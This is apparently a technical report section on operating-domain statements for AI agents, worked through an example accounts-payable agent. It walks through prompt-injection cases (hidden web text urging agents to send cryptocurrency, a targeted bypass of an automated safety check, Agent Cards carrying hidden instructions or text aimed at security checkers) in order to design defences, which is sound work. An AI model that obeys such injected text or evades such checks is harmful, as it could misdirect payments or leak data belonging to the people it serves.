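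A model's resistance to prompt injection depends strongly on how the attack reaches it. In OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in content the agent reads (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect injections therefore succeeded 287 times as often. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports the same weakness in earlier tests of GPT-5.6. Indirect injection is the main concern for an accounts agent because suppliers write to its mailbox, not its chat window.

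Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran the widest recent comparison, a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The overall figures do not separate jailbreaks from injections, so they are only a rough guide to the risk for agents.

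Attackers' success also varied widely around the average. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, but they averaged 133 successes each. A developer who took 2.8% as any given attacker's chance of success would overestimate the danger from most people and underestimate it from the skilled minority. An operating domain has to allow for that minority, because their methods can spread.

The clearest example of the gap between fixed and adaptive tests is Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded with a targeted attack roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

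If attacks occurred at random like weather, 72 clean scenarios would be good evidence that fewer than about 4% of attacks succeed. Rehberger's result is consistent with the firm's measurement because it comes from an input outside the firm's list, and an attacker has no reason to stay on that list. Similarly, PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so the model's clean record on other benchmarks may partly reflect easier tests.

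Criminals have also begun to target agents with prompt injection. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks. Neither report establishes how often the attacks succeed in practice, but an operating domain that permits browsing the open web already includes pages like these.

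### Excluding untrusted content

Developers could exclude untrusted content from the domain, as Waymo excludes widespread snow and ice. They would have to define the exclusion by where text comes from, because excluding hostile text would require a filter to recognise it, and Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tested. A harness can much more easily check that no text was written outside the company, provided it keeps track of each text's source.

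Crossing this boundary is also less dangerous than driving into a snowstorm, which a car can't postpone. The harness can leave an outside email unread in a queue for the clerk while the agent continues with other work. For agents that reorganise internal records or test a company's own code, excluding outside content may barely reduce their usefulness.

The accounts agent would lose much more. Most of its invoices come from suppliers, who could instead enter the amount, invoice number and date in a form with fixed fields. That would keep suppliers' free text away from the agent, but the company would have to persuade them to use the form, and the clerk would have to handle every query, dispute and explanation. An agent that researches suppliers on the web would have almost nothing left to do. In the FIDES experiments, even label-based checks, which restrict untrusted text less strictly, halved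 the number of tasks a basic agent completed.

Exclusion can also fail without anyone changing the rules. If a colleague forwards the fraudster's email, it arrives from a company address but still contains the fraudster's text. A harness that checks only the sender will let it through.

### Recording who can write to the agent

A second option is to accept outside text and make access to the context, so far one property of each counterparty, an attribute of its own. Khlaaf already includes something similar in the "vector" category, which covers the attack surface. For an agent, the permitted values could run from least to most exposed:

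1. Only people inside the company can write text that reaches the agent.
2. Outsiders can fill in fixed fields, such as a date or an amount.
3. Outsiders on an approved list can write freely.
4. Anyone can write freely.

The author has to count every route to the agent, including web pages, file names, tool results and other agents' descriptions of themselves. A supplier who bargains hard but honestly may have the same access as a fraudster, so the value records only opportunity, not anyone's intentions. In this respect the attribute is more like road type than rain, since "public road" implies that strangers may be present without specifying what any of them will do.

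Results for Claude Opus 4.6 support giving exposure its own entry. According to VentureBeat, the attack that succeeded 17.8% of the time through a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Testing only the coding environment would not have revealed the risk in the graphical interface. An author should therefore record the route as well as the value, and attach attack results only to the route tested.

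On its own, this attribute doesn't make the agent less useful, but it doesn't stop attacks either. Its value comes from the rules that depend on it. At the third and fourth levels, for example, developers could require adaptive testing before deployment and a person's approval for payments after the agent has read outside text. Adaptive testing needs skilled people or a lot of computation, and more testing is needed whenever the model or defence changes. Requiring approval gives the clerk back some of the work the agent was meant to take over.

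A limit on attempts could be numerical, like a rain limit. The harness could accept ten messages a day from each unknown sender and pass the rest to the clerk. This would slow an attacker who learns from the agent's replies, but do little against one who uses many addresses or practises elsewhere. It would also delay a genuine supplier who sends more than ten invoices in a day.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

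The third option is to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and to limit the damage it can do. All 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* are designed either to make a model resist an attack or to detect one. None of them relies on fixed limits on what an agent can do, so the experiment is not evidence against such limits.

Suppose the harness lets the accounts agent pay only suppliers on file, only into the bank accounts on file, up to £5,000 per payment and £20,000 per day. An attacker with complete control of the agent could misdirect at most £20,000 in a day, all of it to existing suppliers. The company can calculate this daily maximum without knowing how often injection succeeds, but to calculate the total it needs to know how soon someone will notice. If the agent works through a weekend and nobody looks at the ledger until Monday, the attacker could misdirect up to £40,000.

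The limits make the agent less useful by delaying legitimate work that falls outside them. A £7,000 invoice has to wait for the clerk, as does any payment to a new supplier or a changed bank account. This may be acceptable if most invoices are small and the suppliers rarely change. Similar checks in the airline experiment did not visibly reduce the number of completed tasks. An agent that negotiates contracts with new suppliers would reach its limits much more often, and loosening them would increase the possible loss.

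Limiting how often an agent acts does not prevent some harms. An agent allowed to send only one email a day could still leak the whole customer list in that email. For secrets, the limit has to apply to what the agent can read or where it can send data. An attacker can also use the agent to mislead the clerk, for example by having it report that a supplier has confirmed a new bank account. The approval screen should show the clerk the supplier's record and the original message, separate from the agent's summary.

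Of the three options, limiting consequences is the safest starting point for an agent that must read outside text, because it depends least on predicting what attackers will write. It works better combined with the others. For example, if the office's largest suppliers use a form with fixed fields, fewer free-text emails reach the agent, and the clerk has more time for the payments that exceed the limits. The attribute for outside text identifies which sessions should have the tighter limits.

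### A threat as one kind of hazard

Limiting consequences is also the option closest to ordinary safety engineering. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which prevents a system from harming its environment, from security, which prevents adversaries or other outside conditions from harming the system. But a threat can count as a kind of hazard, and Khlaaf argues that safety analysis can often incorporate threat models when harm is the main concern. Security specialists would still study the attacks, and their findings would inform the wider assessment.

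This suits agents because an injection involves both security and safety. The fraudster compromises the agent, which is a security problem, and the agent then sends the company's money or a customer's details somewhere harmful, which is a safety problem. An assessor who starts from the outcome "the wrong party receives a payment" can apply the same payment limit whether the cause is an attack, a misread invoice or a bank that has switched from pounds to pence.

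Absorption is harder when the assessor has to rate the risk, because Khlaaf's rating needs a probability and an attack's probability isn't stable. The measured success rate of attacks on Auto Mode rose from zero to more than half when a different person tried. ISO/SAE 21434's feasibility rating fits better because it is based on what an attack would require, although Khlaaf warns that threat-scoring methods can be subjective. A cheap tool or a newly published method can suddenly make an attack feasible, so the rating needs a review date.

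An assessor could give any agent that reads text from anyone the highest probability rating and look for mitigations that reduce severity. This would exaggerate the danger for an agent that nobody wants to attack, and might lead its owner to give up useful functions. The owner of an agent of little value to attackers may reasonably accept a lower rating, but criminals have a reason to attack an agent that can make payments.

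## Existing description formats: tool annotations and Agent Cards

Once an assessor has set limits for the accounts agent, its developer has to record them in a format that other people's software can read. Vehicle engineers can use ISO's taxonomy and the templates based on it. Agent developers have several formats for describing tools, agents and permissions, but none was designed to describe an operating domain. Two of these formats belong to working protocols, one for connecting agents to tools and the other for connecting them to each other.

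### Four annotations on a tool

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a standard way to connect agents to tools. Its main software development kits now receive close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A server offers tools, such as a mail search or a payment function. A client, usually part of the agent's harness, calls a tool when the model requests it.

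Since March 2025, a server's developer has been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines them and specifies what a client should assume if one is missing:

| Annotation | Meaning of "true" | Assumed if missing | What a client can do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the request for confirmation |
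| Destructive | The tool's changes can destroy something, not just add to it | True | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same details has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the results for untrusted content |

Under these pessimistic defaults, a client should treat a tool without annotations as able to change or destroy data, unsafe to repeat and able to interact with external entities. This resembles the restrictive mode of an ODD statement, whereas FIDES's default for unlabelled tools is permissive. The Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledged in March 2026 that many servers have no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

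Even a careful developer may find tool annotations hard to fill in. The developer of the accounts agent's payment tool could honestly mark it as non-destructive, because a payment adds an entry to the ledger and deletes nothing, although the money may never come back. Whether the tool is idempotent depends on the bank's idempotency key, which may expire, but the annotation has no time limit.

A wrong answer about whether a call can safely be repeated became more dangerous in July 2026, when a new version of the protocol removed the ability to resume an interrupted reply over the web. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that loses the connection must send the request again as a new one, which brings back the risk of paying the joinery firm twice.

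### Why the protocol calls them hints

The name of each annotation in the protocol ends in "hint", because a server's developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. During the initial review of the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The final specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

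A company that runs its own servers can therefore base approval rules on the annotations, but someone who installs a stranger's server can't safely do so. Most clients don't make this distinction and treat installation as a sign of trust. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out. Like an annotation, a vehicle's rain limit is only a statement, but the vehicle can measure the rain, whereas a client often can't observe what a remote tool has done.

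Even accurate annotations are also limited because a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. A mail search may be harmless by itself, but it can supply the private data or the untrusted content in the three-part combination that Willison warned about. The maintainers describe an attack that began with a malicious instruction in a Google Calendar event. The agent read it through a calendar server and also had a tool for running code on the user's computer. The annotations on both tools could all have been correct. Users often combine tools from several servers, so a server's developer cannot know which combinations will occur.

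The maintainers suggest that a client could block open-world tools in sessions that have accessed private data. However, none of the four annotations identifies private data, so the client would need that information from another source.

### The trust and sensitivity proposal

Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI have proposed SEP-1913, which would fill this gap with trust and sensitivity annotations. According to a summary in the discussion of SEP-1862, a related proposal, servers could mark the results of a call as sensitive, private, open-world or possibly malicious. Rules would carry the marks forward so that sensitive data stays marked. A server could also mark items separately, so a mail search could flag one outside email but not the internal messages returned with it.

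The scheme resembles the labels in FIDES, but it would have the same weakness as the existing hints if a dishonest server supplied the marks. It is also not yet part of the protocol. It was a draft in March and was still a draft in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* in April. The July version listed no changes to the annotations, and on 28 November the Model Context Protocol index did not include SEP-1913 among its accepted or final proposals.

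The charter sets up a group to study annotations, but the group can only make recommendations. One of its open questions is whether an annotation should be able to change between calls. A fixed annotation can describe only how a tool normally behaves, but one that changes could also show the tool's current state, for example that the purchase order lookup is returning yesterday's data.

The July version also removed sessions from the protocol. Each request is now independent, and a server that needs to connect several calls issues a reference for the model to pass back. The agent's harness still has a session, but the server has no session length to limit.

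### What an Agent Card contains

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 so that agents built by different organisations could delegate work to one another. An organisation describes its agent in an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address. Another agent can read the card's text and decide whether to use the agent it describes, without a person reviewing the card.

The card has 14 fields, as Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, set out:

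- **Required (8):** name, description, version, skills, technical capabilities, connection details, default input formats and default output formats.
- **Optional (6):** provider, documentation address, icon address, login methods, security requirements and signatures.

The name, description, skills and provider fields contain free text. Each skill has its own description and can include sample requests. A supplier's card might list "answers invoice queries" with the sample "Has invoice 204 been paid?" This would help the accounts agent find the right agent, but it is a task label with the same weakness as "airline reservations", since it doesn't show which queries the supplier's developers tested or how often the answers were right.

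The free text also lets outsiders write to the agent that reads the card. If the accounts agent can fetch any company's card, it is at the most exposed of the four levels of access, even if its mailbox accepts mail only from suppliers on file. A card's optional signature can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or hidden instructions.

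### A search for cards on the public web

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested an Agent Card from 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid ones, about one per 116,000 domains. Their search would have missed any cards that organisations share through private registries. Two reviewers judged 282 of the cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card included promotional text stating that a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein "should be the top recommendation". An agent choosing between services could treat this text as an instruction rather than dismiss it as advertising, as a person might.

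The researchers distinguish ten ways to manipulate a card:

- **Influencing the choice of agent:** direct instructions to the reader, exaggerated rankings, and instructions aimed at a security checker.
- **Misrepresenting abilities:** false skills, skills that are harmful only in combination, and skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose.
- **Avoiding detection:** lookalike characters, large amounts of distracting text, misleading web addresses, and missing or contradictory information.

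They then asked nine language models to judge cards. On 260 synthetic cards, all containing attacks, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. The table compares five of the judges on those cards and on the real ones, where 28 were suspicious or malicious:

| Judge | Synthetic attacks detected | Suspicious or malicious real cards detected | Benign real cards wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
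| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Phi-4 | 42.7% | 100% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

Mistral Nemo's two detection rates differ so much partly because the scoring differed. A judge had to call a malicious synthetic card "malicious" to get credit, but "suspicious" was enough for the 28 real cards that should have been flagged. GPT-5.5 had the best balance, but 14 of the 39 real cards it flagged were benign. A company could have a person review 39 cards, but that would make automatic discovery less convenient.

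These attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker could keep revising a card until a judge accepted it, much as adaptive attackers did with the prompt injection defences. The study did not test whether agents would obey a manipulated card, or whether agents with benign cards behaved as described.

### Permissions, signed claims and rules

Other formats address some of these weaknesses. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) replaces hints about a tool server with limits on what it can do. The server's developer selects from 18 capabilities, such as reading files, running commands or contacting the network, and lists the selected ones in a manifest similar to an Android app's permissions. The server then runs in a container, an isolated environment that blocks whatever the manifest doesn't permit.

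When the server starts, the user narrows each capability to particular directories or web addresses. In the researchers' example, an agent that documents software is allowed to read the code, write to one README file and fetch pages from one website. An injected instruction to erase the code and send it elsewhere would fail because the agent would have permission to do neither.

The researchers used language models to write manifests for 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of these to the servers' developers, and those who replied said 80.9% of the manifests they reviewed needed no changes. The container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds, so speed is a weak objection to this approach.

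For the accounts agent, a manifest's network permission could limit the payment server to the bank's test address, which would help keep the agent in staging. But once the permission includes the live bank, the container can't distinguish a payment of £4,200 from one of £42,000. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control cannot prevent misuse within the permitted boundaries.

*Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentFacts, an extension of the Agent Card that describes a whole agent. Approved issuers sign the claims. AgentFacts can include measured performance on each declared capability, third-party audits and an expiry time, after which readers should fetch the information again. An expiry time would suit test results that depend on a supplier's website, though the site could change before then.

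Policy Cards are closer to the "we allow" sentences of the Capri statement. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that stays with an agent while it runs. The file holds allow and deny rules, obligations, evidence requirements, and references to frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. The £5,000 payment limit could be one of its rules, but the card's author would still have to decide which conditions need a rule.

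Companies appear to want similar descriptions. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and domain experts and designed a card, unrelated to Google's, that includes an agent's owner, connected tools, level of autonomy and evidence that it has only the access it needs. They suggest that software could update the card with results from continuous evaluations. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in such cards.

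### Conditions the formats leave out

The table compares the conditions an operating domain needs with the four formats that have fixed fields or a fixed vocabulary. It leaves out Policy Cards because their coverage depends on the rules each author writes.

| Condition | Tool annotations | Agent Card | AgentBound manifest | AgentFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | None | Skills and sample requests, in free text | Short description of the server | Declared capabilities |
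| Tools | Four hints about each tool | None | 18 capabilities | None |
| Data | None, unless SEP-1913 succeeds | File formats, but not sensitivity | Access to files, narrowed to directories | File formats, but not sensitivity |
| Target system | None | None | Directories and web addresses, set at run time | None |
| Counterparty | Whether the tool reaches outsiders, but not which ones | How callers must log in | Permitted web addresses | How callers must log in |
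| Session length | None | None | None | None |
| Degraded state | None | None | None | Backup addresses for reaching the agent |

Most of the entries describe what a tool or agent can do or is allowed to do. They are useful for finding a service or blocking an action, as their designers intended. None of the four formats includes session length. The only entry for a degraded state helps a caller reach the agent, but doesn't specify what the agent should do when one of its tools fails.

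Testing conditions are also mostly missing. AgentFacts comes closest because it can include measured performance. But its basic schema lets a developer report that an agent pays 99% of invoices correctly without stating that every test invoice came from a supplier on file or that no session exceeded 40 invoices. A reader couldn't tell whether the 99% applies to a week of invoices from new suppliers.

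### Declaring where the evidence applies

A proposal from November 2026 would add some of this information. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, want agents to carry a "trust profile declaration" stating which uses their developers have evidence for. They call each form of use a configuration, although they mean how people or other agents rely on the output, not the model and its tools. There are four:

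- **Assistive:** a person remains in control and checks the output before it takes effect.
- **Delegated:** the agent acts on its own.
- **Process:** the work goes through repeated rounds of generation, testing and revision.
- **Propagated:** people or other agents reuse the output later.

For each configuration, the declaration would state how strong the evidence is about five properties: whether the output does its job, whether it fits its context, whether people can check it, whether the agent behaves consistently, and how serious its failures are. V and colleagues give the example of a software patch. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main concern is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent installs the same patch without review, evidence about the consequences of failure matters more, because nobody may notice a mistake until the program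 breaks.

The declaration is most useful for showing where evidence is missing. There might be strong evidence that the accounts agent can prepare payments for a clerk to check, but none that it can make them alone. V and colleagues point out that Policy Cards and AgentHub, a registry that links claims about agents to evidence, have no field for this distinction. They also suggest that an agent passing work to another attach a note listing anything it couldn't verify. The accounts agent could use such a note to report that nobody has confirmed a supplier's new bank account.

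The proposal is conceptual and is not supported by experiments. V and colleagues leave open the format of the declaration, how to grade evidence, and how to combine declarations from several agents. Developers would also describe their own evidence, whereas an outside body would run its own tests for the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues proposed. More importantly for an operating domain, the four configurations do not cover data sensitivity, counterparties or session length.

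If each of the seven attributes in the comparison with vehicles had only three permitted values, adding those conditions would create 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations, far more than most developers could test. Listing the tested values of each attribute separately would hide which combinations were untested. For example, if a developer tested 40-invoice sessions with known suppliers and five-invoice sessions with new ones, separate lists would permit 40-invoice sessions with new suppliers, which nobody had tested. The declaration should therefore list each tested combination and treat the others as untested unless the developer gives a reason for extending the results.

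A company that runs both the tool server and the client could try this without a new standard. The Model Context Protocol lets developers add private fields to a tool's description, and its maintainers recommend using them to test an idea before proposing it formally. Other companies' clients would ignore the fields, but the accounts office could program its own harness to read them. If a field recorded the model version and session length used in testing, and the current session didn't match, the harness could prepare payments without scheduling them.

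## A complete operating-domain statement for one agent

A developer who sets separate limits on an agent's tools, data and sessions still has to combine them in one document, because some limits depend on others. The text format in Khastgir's vehicle taxonomy works well for this because its "we allow" and "we do not allow" lines end with a list of exceptions.

### The statement

The statement below is an invented example for the accounts agent, and nobody has tested an agent against it. Its details draw partly on two published examples. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) divides accounts-payable work into jobs such as invoice capture, validation, payment proposals and payment execution, which are more precise than "handling invoices". *TRACE* (2026) includes a sample payment procedure that matches each invoice with the order and the receipt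 for the goods.

- **Configuration.** We allow only the model, instructions, tool list and harness that we tested on 1 December.
- **Task class.** We allow reading invoices, matching them with orders and goods receipts, preparing payments and scheduling them. We do not allow changing orders, adding suppliers or negotiating.
- **Tools.** We allow searches of mail, orders and receipts, email to company addresses, and payments to bank accounts on file, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day. We do not allow a shell, a browser or email to anyone else.
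- **Data labels.** We allow data labelled public, internal or supplier bank details. We do not allow payroll data or unlabelled data.
- **Target system.** We allow the live ledger with the live bank, or the test ledger with the test bank. We do not allow a mixture.
- **Counterparties.** We allow mail from colleagues and from suppliers on file, whether people or agents. We allow the agent to read mail from unknown senders but not to act on it. We do not allow changes to an amount, due date or bank account at a supplier's request.
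- **Session length.** We allow up to 40 invoices or four hours, whichever comes first. We do not allow a new session to start from an old session's summary.
- **State of the tools.** We allow order data less than an hour old and a bank interface that has passed its test payment. We do not allow a new payment while the outcome of an earlier one is unknown.

Exceptions:

1. In a session that has read mail from an unknown sender, we do not allow scheduling payments.
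2. When the order data is too old or the bank fails its test, we allow preparing payments but not scheduling them.
3. In a session that has read supplier bank details, we allow email only to the clerk.
4. After the 25th invoice in a session, we allow payments only up to £1,000.

The figures in the fourth exception are guesses, which the developer would have to replace after testing.

Each line also needs an observer and a response:

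| Line | Who can observe the value during a run | What happens at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Harness | The session does not start |
| Task class | Harness for actions, agent for the meaning of a request | The agent leaves the request for the clerk |
| Tools | Harness | The harness rejects the call and sends larger payments to the clerk |
| Data labels | Harness, if the operator has labelled the source correctly | The harness refuses to open the file |
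| Target system | Harness, by trying its keys on both systems; operator for network rules | The session does not start, or stops before the next payment |
| Counterparties | Harness for the sender's address, nobody for who is really writing | The harness withdraws scheduling, or holds a requested change for the clerk |
| Session length | Harness | The agent finishes the current invoice, and a new session starts from the ledger |
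| State of the tools | Harness, from timestamps and the test payment | The agent prepares payments, and marks any unknown outcome in the ledger |

The harness can also enforce all four exceptions, because it records which senders, labels and invoices have appeared in the session. It can't detect when a fraudster has taken over a supplier's mailbox, so the payment limits and the fixed list of bank accounts have to contain the damage if that happens.

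The closest published equivalent comes from finance. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, propose describing each deployed agent *D* by five items:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

*T* is the level of autonomy, *O* the operational design domain, *A⁺* and *A⁻* the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* the controls that contain the agent. The invoice statement puts most of these under one heading, but the content is similar. Hsu and colleagues also specify what would disprove each claim. For example, the claim about the domain fails if the agent keeps operating outside it, and the claim about human approval fails if the logs show people accepting requests by reflex.

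At T3, the fourth of the five autonomy levels, an agent handles the whole task within its limits and asks a person for help when a defined trigger occurs. The accounts agent works at this level, so it needs a clerk on duty. Vehicle taxonomies leave people out of the ODD, but a company that runs this agent overnight should add a fifth exception: when no clerk is available, the agent may only prepare payments.

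### Three invoices

**Inside the domain.** The joinery firm, a supplier on file, emails an invoice for £4,200, the twelfth of the session. The invoice matches the order and the goods receipt, the order data is 20 minutes old, and the bank has passed its test. The agent has read only mail from colleagues and suppliers on file during the session, and the day's payments total £9,000. The harness schedules the payment.

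**Outside the domain.** Everything is the same, except that the agent has just read a message from an unknown company offering office plants. The statement allows the agent to read the message and to pay the joinery firm, but its first exception rules out making the payment after reading the message. The agent therefore prepares the payment and the clerk schedules it. The harness doesn't have to decide whether the plant company is honest. The agent would probably have paid the invoice correctly here too, but a developer who tested it only within the domain has no evidence of that. Bensalem and colleagues likewise say that once their robot leaves its domain, later guarantees no longer hold, whatever it can physically do.

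The statement doesn't settle whether the agent may pay one invoice for six doors. The £4,200 total and the quantity match the order, and the receipt shows that six doors arrived, so the invoice seems to belong to the permitted task. But the supplier's email adds, "As agreed with Sam, four are in pine, and the saving covers fitting." If Sam never agreed, paying the invoice would accept a change to the order, which the agent may not make. The statement doesn't specify whether a "match" includes the material.

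ASAM's *OpenODD* requires a clear boundary for every attribute, and its restrictive mode would exclude a case that the statement leaves out. That default helps only if some part of the system detects that the case is undecided. The harness would find that the numbers match and schedule the payment, and only the agent reads the sentence about pine.

The developer could tell the agent to stop whenever an email describes the goods differently from the order, but the boundary would then depend on how the agent interprets free text, which is difficult to measure consistently. The statement could instead require item codes to match on every line. An invoice test in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) requires line-by-line matching and also has someone correct a goods receipt during the task, which turns a valid invoice into a discrepancy. Matching item codes would put the pine doors outside the domain if the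 supplier used the right code, but a supplier who copied the old code would still be paid.

### The cost of testing

To test the statement, the developer needs a manageable number of values for each of the seven attributes. Here are four for each, including some that the statement forbids:

| Attribute | Test values |
|---|---|
| Task class | Read, match, prepare a payment, schedule a payment |
| Tools | Searches only; searches and email; searches and payments; all three |
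| Data labels | Public, internal, supplier bank details, payroll |
| Target system | Both test, both live, only the ledger live, only the bank live |
| Counterparty | Colleague, supplier on file, supplier's agent on file, unknown sender |
| Session length | 1, 10, 25 or 40 invoices |
| State of the tools | All working, old order data, bank timing out, changed bank interface |

Seven attributes with four values each have 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from different attributes appear together in at least one test. Seven attributes form 21 pairs of attributes, each with 4 × 4 pairs of values, so there are 336 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers 21 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. Sixteen would be enough only if no pair of values appeared twice, which is impossible here. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*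 (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives the minimum as 21 tests.

The case for testing so few combinations comes from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a NASA application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures. Testing every pair of values would have found 93% of the failures, and testing every group of three would have found 98%. In the other software they studied, groups of four to six values were enough to trigger every failure. But Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, and they don't consider it sufficient for critical systems.

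The accounts agent could easily have a fault that pairwise tests miss, such as paying twice only when it is scheduling a payment, the bank times out and the session has reached 40 invoices. Covering every group of three values would take at least 64 tests and no more than 151, because Kuhn and colleagues cite a set of 151 for ten four-valued attributes, and three of those attributes can be dropped. Covering groups of four would take at least 256. *STELLAR* (2026) already uses four-way combinations as a baseline for testing language model applications, so this amount of work is not unusual. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering groups of four to six, but notes that even this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

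It is uncertain whether most agent failures also involve only a few factors. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests deep learning systems, describes this as an assumption of the method. In ordinary software, a fault may be in a branch of code that depends on two variables. But a language model takes in the invoice, the sender's message and 39 earlier invoices as one text, and any part of it can influence the next step.

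Agents also vary between runs. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, faulty code fails whenever pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, so one test under those conditions finds the fault. *AdaT$^2$* (2026), however, notes that agents bound by a written policy behave inconsistently on repeated trials. If the accounts agent failed on one combination in 5% of runs, a single run would miss the problem 95% of the time, and ten runs would miss it about 60% of the time. A developer who wanted 300 clean runs of each combination, as evidence of 99% reliability, would need 6,300 runs for the pairwise set and about 4.9 million for all combinations.

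Forbidden values can also leave pairs untested. Each value must be paired with all four values of every other attribute, so it appears in at least four tests. At least eight of the 21 tests therefore mix a live system with a test one, and the harness should refuse to start them. Those tests would still count as covering pairs such as "unknown sender, 40 invoices", although the agent never read a message. The developer should test permitted combinations in one set, then add forbidden values one at a time in another, where stopping is the correct result.

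The choice of attributes also affects which combinations a test of "every pair" covers, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for tests of systems that answer questions about images. Suppose the developer splits the counterparty into two attributes, known or unknown and person or agent. Pairwise tests would then include a known party in a 40-invoice session and an agent in a 40-invoice session, but they might never include a known agent in a session of that length. Testing only four session lengths could also miss a fault that begins at the 33rd invoice, when an old instruction drops out of the context window.

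Pairwise tests also ignore the order of events. An agent that pays the joinery firm and then reads the plant company's message stays within the statement, but one that reads the message before paying breaks it, even though both sessions have the same values. Kuhn and colleagues treat order as a separate problem with its own kind of test set.

Finally, every test needs a known correct result. *AGIBenchmark* checks whether the invoices the agent posted are exactly those that matched. An invoice-screening test in *AppSci-Bench* separately scores the share of faulty invoices the agent caught, because missing one is the costly error. Hsu and colleagues would refuse to issue a profile for an agent that failed a minimum safety requirement, however good its average score. For the accounts agent, a single payment to a bank account that isn't on file should fail the whole set of tests.

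### Deriving the domain from records

Instead of writing limits and testing them, a developer could start from records of past operation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* describes a way to do this for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, such as altitude and speed. The method removes near-duplicates, then surrounds each remaining point *i* with a score that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

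αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ)

Here *x* is the situation to be judged, *k* runs over the conditions, and σᵢₖ sets how far the point's influence reaches along condition *k*. Points with close neighbours get a wide reach and isolated points a narrow one. The scores then combine into one:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

If two records give a new situation scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give scores near zero, the combined score is about 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The situation is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using records that were not used to build the domain, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future cases, such as 10%. If the developer knows that certain points lie outside the domain, the method first reduces the influence of nearby records until those points score below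 a fixed cap.

The method was tested on two parts of a collision avoidance system whose true domains were known, using 622,110 records for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test situations it accepted were inside the true domain. With the 10% setting, though, it accepted only 59% of the situations inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records did not cover the rest.

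The method is good at excluding regions where there are no data. In one test, the researchers removed all records of aircraft at nearly the same height shortly before their closest approach. A simple outline drawn around the remaining points wrongly accepted 54.7% of situations from the gap. The method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples of what to exclude. Like the outline, separate lines in a written statement admit untested combinations unless the author adds an exception.

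However, the region covers everywhere an agent has worked, whether or not it worked safely. Suppose that after the lookup failure in October, the accounts agent had spent a month paying invoices without checking the orders. Those payments would be in the records, and the method would place them inside the domain unless someone first removed them or marked them as outside.
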